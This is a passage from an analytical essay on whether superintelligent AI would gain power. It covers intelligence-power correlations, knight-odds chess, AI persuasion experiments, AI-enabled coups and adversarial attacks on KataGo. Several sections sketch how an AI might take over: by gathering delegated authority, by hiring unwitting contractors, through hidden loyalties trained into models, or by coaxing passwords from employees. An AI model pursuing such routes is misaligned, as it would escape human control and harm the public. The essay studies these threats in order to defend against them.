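Here r is the correlation between intelligence and power across all minds, r' is the correlation among humans alone, and u is the spread of human intelligence as a fraction of the spread across all minds. We can derive the formula by measuring both intelligence and power in standard deviations for all minds. One extra unit of intelligence then goes with r extra units of power, and everything else that affects power contributes a variance of 1 − r². Among humans, intelligence has a standard deviation of only u, so it accounts for a standard deviation of ru in power, or a variance of r²u². Dividing ru by the total standard deviation of power among humans gives r'.

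Suppose the correlation across all minds is 0.8 and humans span a fifth of the spread, so u is 0.2. Then r' is 0.16/√(0.36 + 0.0256), or about 0.26. Intelligence could therefore be the main source of power among minds in general and still explain only about 7% of the differences in power among people, since 0.26 squared is 0.07. (This happens to match the 7% that the three traits explained in the study of company size, but the values of r and u are invented, so the match is a coincidence.)

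We can't tell from the formula which values are right. A correlation of 0.26 among humans would also fit a correlation of 0.47 across all minds if humans spanned half the spread, or 0.26 if they spanned all of it. The weak link between intelligence and power among people is therefore poor evidence against a strong link across all minds, and no evidence for one.

The calculation also treats intelligence as a single quantity, although AI systems have mixtures of ability that no person has. It assumes that each extra unit of intelligence adds the same amount of power everywhere on the scale, which Hanania denies. It also assumes that the other sources of power do not depend on what kind of mind one has. But people have legal rights, bodies and fellow citizens, and an AI starts without them, so a person and an AI of equal intelligence might have very unequal power.

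Even if all the assumptions hold, a strong correlation between intelligence and power does not by itself put a slightly superhuman AI in charge of the world. An AI five human standard deviations above average in intelligence would have an IQ of 175. With the same values of r and u, that intelligence would add 0.8 units of power, and the standard deviation of power among humans is 0.62. If power follows a bell curve, the AI could expect to have more power than about 90% of people. To match the most powerful of eight billion people through intelligence alone, it would have to be about 25 standard deviations above average. That figure is only a rough illustration, because nobody knows whether the linear relationship or the bell curve extends that far.

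Some of Patel's readers replied in a simpler way, asking whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. Probably not, which suggests that power requires a fair amount of intelligence along with other traits. A true superintelligence would also presumably exceed people in persistence, judgment and dealing with others, which are the qualities the Swedish psychologists were rating. Patel's objection is strongest against a system that is brilliant at science and code and ordinary at everything else. (The next section looks at measurements of how well AI persuades.)

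### Chimpanzees, language and culture

People also defend the link between intelligence and power by comparing species. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person, yet people decide how much forest chimpanzees have and keep some in zoos. If a difference in intelligence gave humans this control, a larger difference might give a superintelligence similar control over humans.

*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* attributes human power to language instead. On this view, humans were just intelligent enough to develop complex language, which let billions of people combine what they learned. A person has power over a chimpanzee because of guns and metal cages, which many people developed through long trial and error rather than pure thought. The post suggests that a chimpanzee might be intelligent enough for each step, but that chimpanzees have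 no way to pass the steps on. An AI would not have this advantage over people, since people already have language.

History partly supports this. People with brains much like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so a large brain alone did not bring control of the planet. But when scientists raised chimpanzees among people, surrounded them with human speech and tools, and taught them signs for years, the animals learned only a small part of what a human child picks up. To gain such control, a species seems to need both a culture and the kind of brain that can use it.

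Accumulated knowledge would therefore not be the obstacle for AI that it was for early humans, because a model learns from human writing during training. But humans have the same knowledge, so an AI would need a new advantage in combining and using it to gain a comparable lead. One reader of Patel's essay suggests communication as that advantage. The reader argues that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer memories, and that AIs face fewer barriers in communicating with one another than with people. The agents in OpenAI's mathematics run, however, still communicated much as people do.

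The comparison also leaves out that people build AI systems, can test them, and can decide how many there will be, at least for now, whereas chimpanzees could do none of this with the first humans. Humans also took a very long time to gain their advantage, so the comparison suggests that a large difference in ability can eventually lead to control, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly.

### What intelligence does for groups

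Patel also gives a reason to take less comfort from his objection. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel attributes this to spillovers, saying that people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organize projects such as making semiconductors. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire.

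The national correlation is weaker evidence for spillovers than it looks. Suppose ability explains a tenth of the differences in income between individuals and luck explains the rest. In a country of ten million people, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, so average income would follow average ability closely even if nobody gained from having clever neighbors. Wealth can also raise test scores, because richer countries feed and teach their children better. To show spillovers, a researcher would have to find that an extra point of average IQ raises a country's average income by more than an extra point of one person's IQ raises that person's income.

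Trevithick's case illustrates spillovers more directly, since Britain gained far more from his engine than he did. With AI, one company could keep more of the gain. If one instance of a model makes a useful discovery, the company that runs the model can share it with every other instance the same day and keep it from competitors. The company would then profit from the discoveries of thousands of instances. This depends on the instances working well together, and the experiments in the previous section found that groups of agents often do not.

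Patel concludes that the right model is automated firms that "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", not a single AI that outthinks everyone. One reader doubted that the two are so different, since Amazon beats its competitors partly by thinking very hard about its supply chain. Another agreed that AI collectives are the right model but said this should not reassure anyone. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, a commenter wrote that a great physicist may be hopeless at politics and a politician may know little physics, but that Patel's distinction would disappear in an AI that understood both and ran as thousands of cooperating copies.

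If power comes from authority and trust, a threat model should consider how an AI might receive them. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Communist Party largely through an office that let him appoint its officials, and many of his colleagues had considered the work dull. An AI may not have to scheme for such a position. As one of Patel's readers pointed out, the institutions that make AI systems smarter also put them to work in the economy, infrastructure and defense. A company might let an agent screen job applicants because it does this well, then let it decide whom to hire. After a few years, the agent might have chosen much of the company's management. The security officer at the water company would learn more by listing which decisions a person can still overrule than by estimating the agent's IQ.

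### Chess with a piece missing

An AI that sought power would start with few of the resources people have, so it matters how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Chess players have long measured this with "odds" games, in which the stronger side starts without a piece. A master with an extra knight will normally beat an equally skilled opponent.

Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play strong humans at a handicap, known as odds. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results of the first two knight-odds matches against elite grandmasters. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes an account of the third match by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs at home. Later in the same discussion, Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had lost nearly every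 game. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes matches with Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players. Two later announcements, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), cover larger handicaps.

| The program gives up | Human opponent | Pace for the human | Result for the program |
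|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | Fast | 2 wins, 6 losses, 2 draws |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast | 6 wins, 1 loss, 7 draws |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 win, 2 losses, 5 draws |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 8.5 to 0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Fast | Won 14 to 2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 2 losses, 5 draws |
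| Rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 5 losses, 8 draws |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14 to 20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight challenge, which several other grandmasters failed, and even he had a losing record on his first day at that fast pace. So in fast games, skill can make up for a disadvantage that would make most players resign at once.

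The program's results also depended on the kind of skill it had, and practice at playing from behind was more useful than excellence at normal chess. Navara and Liang had nearly the same rating, but Navara easily beat an ordinary version of the program, while Liang lost to a version trained specifically for odds games. The trained versions avoid even trades because, as Kaufman explains, a side that is behind 9 to 8 is better off than one that is behind 5 to 4. They keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. In Jerusalem, every human who won at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by another program, and the winners usually found ways to simplify the game.

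The program performed much worse when its opponents had more time. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games against top-50 grandmasters, which is higher than any human's rating. In the slow Jerusalem games, it performed like a player rated 2321, a strong amateur. With a gap of nearly 600 points, the higher-rated player can expect to score about 97% of the points. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that with plenty of time, a strong grandmaster can score evenly against the program at knight odds, and a player one title lower can do so at rook odds. In Jerusalem, the program moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Rules that slow a decision down, such as a waiting period before a large payment, may therefore reduce a more skillful opponent's advantage without making anyone more intelligent.

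A board game is still a limited guide to power. Both players can see every piece and know every rule, and the program has practiced the exact game it will play. By December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million games, but no one can attempt to take over a country that many times. The human also has to play alone, while people in real conflicts can call for help, change the rules, switch off the computer or use AI systems of their own.

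Chess may also understate the danger in some ways. A player who loses can start a new game with all the pieces back, which a country that loses its power grid cannot do. A chess program also makes only one move at a time, while an AI with many copies could act in many places at once.

The size of the handicap matters as much as skill. Even without a rook, the program has a queen and most of its other pieces. With only its king, it could never win, however well it played, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. An AI with no money, no passwords and no one willing to act for it would be in much the same position, but an AI that manages a company's accounts and orders its equipment would not.

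## Whether an AI would need charisma: persuasion contests between AI systems and people

Gandhi and Hitler both started without political office or an army, and each won millions of followers largely by speaking and writing. People who picture a superintelligence as a very clever person may assume that an AI seeking power would have to do the same. This assumption leads to opposite threat models. AI looks fairly harmless if the imagined genius is too awkward to attract followers, but defenders who imagine a charismatic speaker will look for a machine that can captivate a crowd. Researchers have now measured how well AI persuades in several very large experiments, and the results fit neither picture.

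### AI against champion debaters and fundraisers

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with a persuader for several minutes, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, so the researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults in total. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The researchers estimated that an AI using every method that helped would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially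 disagreed.

Opinions about presidential candidates can be harder to move. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one candidate or the other in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and a chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional ads that researchers had tested in the two previous elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The US shifts may have been smaller because Americans had already heard nearly every argument about Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a test on a less familiar question,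 a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human persuader, without saying which. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, and the best performers in most of the human groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

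| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift the humans produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, after about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
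| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. (The last row compares them only with the AI's results in the same round. Measured that way, its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.)

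The results for individual persuaders are the most relevant to charisma. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people. The most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Persuaders within the same group typically differed by less than a point, so no one stood out as exceptionally persuasive. That may be due as much to text chat, which hides a speaker's voice, face and reputation, as to the people themselves.

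The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

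### Why the AI won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds each to write, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This result matters for the human-genius picture because the AI persuaded about as well as a thoroughly prepared champion debater when it had to work at a person's pace. The rest of its advantage came from how much it could write. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute. Most adults read several times faster than that, so the human persuaders left their readers waiting for much of the conversation. Speech is faster than typing, so the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken argument. It might also be smaller where people can send prepared text,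 since the researchers disabled pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI used its extra words to make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, though averages of large groups make such relationships look stronger than they are for individuals. Slowing the AI also reduced both its length and its number of claims, so the experiment shows that how much the AI says matters, but not exactly why. More claims might add up, give each reader a better chance of meeting the one argument that suits them, or simply make a case look strong.

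Training also made much difference. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial one. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points. A threat model that covers only the largest AI companies would therefore miss some capable persuaders.

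In these experiments, telling the model about the participant's views, age or politics added only about 0.4 points, though people often imagine a manipulator who studies a victim and finds exactly the right words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models had only a few survey answers to work with. These studies did not test an assistant that has read someone's private messages for years, which would know far more.

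The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a side effect. Telling a model to invent information made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive, which suggests that a model asked for ever more facts runs out of true ones. In the 2026 contests, participants were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when few of the persuader's claims were false as when many were.

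*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), however, found that asking models for facts made no overall difference to how persuasive they were. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the same fact-heavy instructions on two American issues. The instructions raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. (These figures are changes in the share of people on the AI's side, so they are not comparable with the points above.) When another model rated the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. Calls to action had the strongest relation, though models may urge people to act mainly when they already seem to agree.

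The disagreement is limited. Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a model cited evidence, whereas the British team counted claims, which a model can make without citing anything. The slowed-down and full-speed AIs had the same fact-heavy instructions, so doubts about those instructions do not affect the comparison between them. However, the new results suggest that the best instructions differ from model to model, so a developer who tests a model with only one set may badly underestimate how persuasive it can be.

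### What charisma does for a human leader

*Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) defines charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". A charismatic leader tells people what the group stands for, shows that he or she shares their feelings, and puts both into memorable images, which is different from sending 37 factual claims in 14 minutes.

Charisma has measurable effects on work. In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2019) hired temporary workers to prepare envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign and had some of them listen to a charismatic speech. Those workers produced about 17% more than workers who heard a standard speech, which is close to the effect of paying for performance. Antonakis and colleagues (2021) later published a version that added laboratory games in which players chose how much to give to a common fund.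 Charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19%, though the effect varied with the social setting.

The common-fund games involve coordination, which the persuasion experiments leave out. A player in such a game gains by giving only if others give too, so a speech that everyone hears can help simply because each player knows that the others heard it. A rally works similarly. An AI that holds a million private conversations may change a million opinions and still leave each person thinking that no one else has changed their mind. The AI could tell them about one another, but this would help only if they believed it.

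An AI could probably learn to write charismatic speeches, and greater intelligence could make it better at them. *Charisma is a costly signal* (Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary people, public officials and 41 US presidents, and found that more intelligent people tended to use more of the techniques of charismatic speech. On the paper's theory, audiences respond to these techniques because they are hard to master and so reveal something about the leader. If anyone with a phone can use AI to produce a stirring speech, the speech no longer reveals much about the leader, and audiences may come to rely more on what the leader has done.

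Nor is it clear that charisma would have helped in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to appeal to people's moral values, and others to listen and draw out personal experiences, as the most successful door-to-door campaigners do. Both did worse than a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. In 71% of the human conversations in 2026, the persuaders said that they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and they did no better than the others. (A later section covers tests of how well language models understand emotions.)

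### From a changed opinion to a loyal follower

A ruler needs people who will act, and often make sacrifices to do so. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

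Across the conditions in each experiment, there was no clear relation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies, including emotional appeals and small escalating commitments, raised it by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. This is more useful to someone who wants to mobilize an existing movement than to an AI without one.

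Loyalty also has to last, and the AI's effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared within about five months. These results are poor evidence of devotion, but they are some evidence that the AI's arguments really changed people's minds, since participants who were only being polite would probably have gone straight back to their old answers.

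Repeated conversations might do more. Suppose a person talks to an AI once a month, each talk adds 13 points, and 40% of any shift survives until the next talk, roughly as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The total shift just after each talk would level off at about 22 points (the solution to x = 0.4x + 13), then fall to about 9 before the next talk. On these assumptions, a year of monthly conversations would make a large and fairly stable difference without producing a fanatic. But nobody has tested whether the effects of political conversations add up this way. People might tire of the arguments, or come to trust the AI more each month.

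In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, and nobody argued for the other side. Outside a study, an AI first has to get someone to talk to it about politics for ten minutes. If a chatbot moved 2% of voters by 10 points each, the average voter would move by 0.2 points, less than the 0.3 points from an advertisement that moved 60% of voters by half a point. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that real campaigns contain many competing messages, and that people can avoid a source they dislike. An opponent may also have an equally persuasive AI.

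These limits matter less to an attacker who doesn't need followers to stay loyal for years, as a political leader does. Somebody stealing passwords needs each victim to make only one mistake. If an AI asks 10,000 employees for their passwords and one in a thousand agrees, it gets ten. The experiments measure the average effect on opinion well, but they provide little evidence about that one in a thousand, or about whether an AI could persuade a trained guard to break an important rule. A later section describes role-plays that have tried to test the second question, with a person playing a confined AI.

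### Influence without charm

The agent at the water company schedules the pumps, so the night shift already carries out its work orders. It could get a gate opened by adding the job to Tuesday's list, without having to persuade the crew. An emotional appeal might even make them distrust it.

Like the hiring agent in the previous section, the pump agent gained its authority by being useful, and nobody had to admire it. Chen and colleagues warn that as voters come to rely on AI agents for political information, anyone who gained control of those agents could use that dependence to run a mass persuasion campaign. People would come to the agents with questions, so the campaign would not have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 paper on debaters and canvassers that if both sides in an election use the same AI models, the company supplying them can favor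 one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

Money is another substitute for charm. In the envelope experiment, performance pay raised output about as much as a charismatic speech, at least for dull, harmless work. Paying people also lets an employer stay hidden. An AI with access to a bank account could hire one contractor to rent a building, another to receive a delivery and a third to install equipment, and none of them would have to know who was paying or why. Hiring people for openly criminal work would be much harder, since some of the people the AI approached would go to the police.

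An AI might also remove the need for cooperation by doing the work itself. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could seize a state this way. According to its summary, even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow included the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

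Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely. An institution's AI workforce might be loyal only to the person at the top, so that a president who replaced officials with AI would also remove the people who might object. Someone at an AI developer might train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army or a ministry later adopts. Or a few people might have sole use of the most capable systems and get ahead of everyone else in weapons, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. A plotter with enough of the other advantages could succeed with little persuasion.

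The summary of an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, describes three forms the seizure itself could take. Plotters might turn an existing military against the government. A private group might build its own AI-controlled armed force. Or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the courts, agencies and other checks on the office. The elected leader would still need to persuade people in order to win the election, but would depend less on them afterward.

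Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These defenses have little to do with resisting persuasion. Teaching the public to recognize AI-written propaganda would not stop a coup that didn't involve the public.

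### Whether trust can be skipped

If power rests on authority and trust, as Patel argues, these routes may still depend on both. Money works only if other people accept it and a bank agrees to hold it. An agent has authority over pumps only because managers gave it that authority, and they can take it back. Robot soldiers need factories, fuel and spare parts, and for now people supply nearly all of these. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. A group that seized a capital without persuading anyone would still have to get people to pay taxes.

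The philosopher David Hume made a more general version of this argument in 1741. He wrote that every government rests on opinion because the governed always outnumber their rulers, and that even a sultan who drives his subjects like animals must lead his own guards like men. This is a strong argument against a lone AI in a world where people do most of the work. It gets weaker as machines take over that work, because Hume assumed that force has to come from people, and a ruler doesn't have to win over an automated guard.

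Whether an AI could do without trust therefore depends partly on timing. An AI that tried to seize power today would need a great many people to cooperate, and shifting their opinions by a few points on a scale would not achieve that. After companies and armies had spent years handing over their work to AI, it might need very few. People would have trusted the AI during those years, but only as they trust a payroll system, which they judge by whether it makes mistakes. A system needs no charisma to earn that kind of trust. The trust is also easier to withdraw, since few people feel loyal to payroll software, but withdrawing it helps only while someone else can still do the job.

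A human plotter would also have to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued on LessWrong that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI (one with goals its users did not intend) to take power for itself. The plotter would need the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A conventional dictator who suspects one general can ask another to watch him, but he would have no one independent to ask if copies of one model had replaced the generals.

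## Superhuman Go programs, their unfamiliar strengths and their blind spots

Go programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. In 2022, researchers found a strategy that beats top Go programs but would fail against an ordinary amateur. Go therefore shows unusually clearly how a machine's strengths and weaknesses can differ from those of a human genius.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one color that connect along the lines form a group, which stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. When the opponent fills the last empty point, they remove the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both in one turn. Players call a safe group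 alive and a group that can't avoid capture dead.

### How a Go program learns

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes its method. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. A search then uses the network to select continuations to explore and to evaluate them. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the games' results. The better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. The KataGo project, which runs on volunteers' computers, counts about 106 million training games since November 2020.

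The search can't examine every continuation, because there are far too many. It follows promising lines one position at a time, and at each step it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated chance of winning across the positions already examined after that move. P(a) is the probability that the network assigned to the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move from there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. If c is 1 and N is 10,000, a move with a probability of 50% starts with a bonus of 50, while a move with a probability of one in 10,000 starts with 0.01. The search will spend much time on the unlikely move only if the positions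 after it get good estimates. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

### Move 37 and the early corner invasion

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used an earlier form of this method when it played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had trained it first on human games and then by self-play. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Professionals avoided such moves. By convention, stones on the third line secure territory along the edge and stones on the fourth build strength toward the center, so a push from the fifth line seemed to give the opponent too much. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match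 four games to one.

AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The search chose the move anyway because it led to positions that the program rated highly. A program can overcome a poor first suggestion this way only if it judges the later positions correctly.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which the network had rated about equally unlikely. According to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, but its estimate of its chances of winning did not drop until about move 87. Fortune (2016) reported that Hassabis expected the loss to help his team find weaknesses in the program.

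Programs also overturned conventions about the opening. Teachers used to warn students against invading a corner early at the point three lines from both edges, because the invader gets only a small corner while the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Later versions of AlphaGo often invaded there in the first few moves, and professionals soon copied them, because the wall was worth less than people had thought. But AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned from the rules alone, also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, though it later abandoned some of them.

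The early invasion had always been legal, and any beginner could have tried it. But strong players had learned from teachers who advised against it, and their opponents had the same training. A mistaken convention could therefore survive as long as nobody punished it. In this sense, human Go was also a kind of self-play, and the whole community shared the same blind spots.

### How people play now

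Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how professional play changed between 1980 and 2026. They treated each position as a network whose nodes are groups of stones and areas that neither side controls yet. To find the links, they had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end, added a random stone, and recorded which predictions changed together. They defined "tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, so tension grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. For six groups with links of equal strength w, the tension is w if they are fighting in three separate pairs and 5w if every group affects every other.

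Tension in professional games was fairly flat from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked from 2016 to 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Modern professionals leave more of the board unresolved, much as the programs do. Cerioli and colleagues also cite studies in which players with access to AI made better and more original moves, though other work found that they converged on fewer patterns.

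The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. In 2008 the best programs needed a head start of about seven stones to beat a professional, so they are unlikely to have taught professionals much. High tension also does not indicate skill by itself. Random moves produce more of it than expert play for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters because they leave many weak groups on the board. Professionals' games look different from both because they show coordination across the whole board. But professionals' error rates still climb through the late middle of the game as unsettled fights accumulate, while those of tournament programs seem to stay low. People have found it easier to learn to enter the positions that programs prefer than to learn to handle them.

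Go players corrected some very old blind spots within a few years of seeing them exposed, which is encouraging for defenders in one respect. They were able to do this because DeepMind published AlphaGo's games and anyone could study with programs like KataGo. But an attacker who found a comparable gap in a bank's defenses would have no reason to publish it.

### A bad player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It had no access to the network's weights, so anyone able to run a copy of KataGo could have done the same.

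The adversary started with random moves. It would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned very little, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version from KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they also increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary won by something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while a few enemy stones remained inside its territory. Human players would agree that those stones were dead, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, they kept the territory around them from counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo had used. The researchers stopped this by preventing KataGo from passing too early, then trained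 a new adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary exploits a flaw in how KataGo judges the board. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring will die unless KataGo captures the inner group or connects the ring to safety. KataGo has many turns to do this, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

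With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, by the researchers' estimate. The adversary beat it at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of games. (That test had only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

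The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional, but the adversary plays terrible Go and loses to human amateurs. The ranking is therefore circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, whereas most people expect a player who beats the champion to beat everyone the champion beats.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this bad should almost never win. People did better once they understood the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat anyone. Other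 players have used the method against FineArt, Sai and ELF OpenGo. In The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, Pelrine says that intermediate amateurs could use it and that the program missed dangers a human would easily notice.

### Why self-play leaves the gap

A program that trains by playing itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, it does so for both sides. The side that owns the ring does not defend it, and the other side does not use twenty moves to surround a group it rates as impossible to capture. The ring therefore survives, the rating appears correct, and training leaves the error in place.

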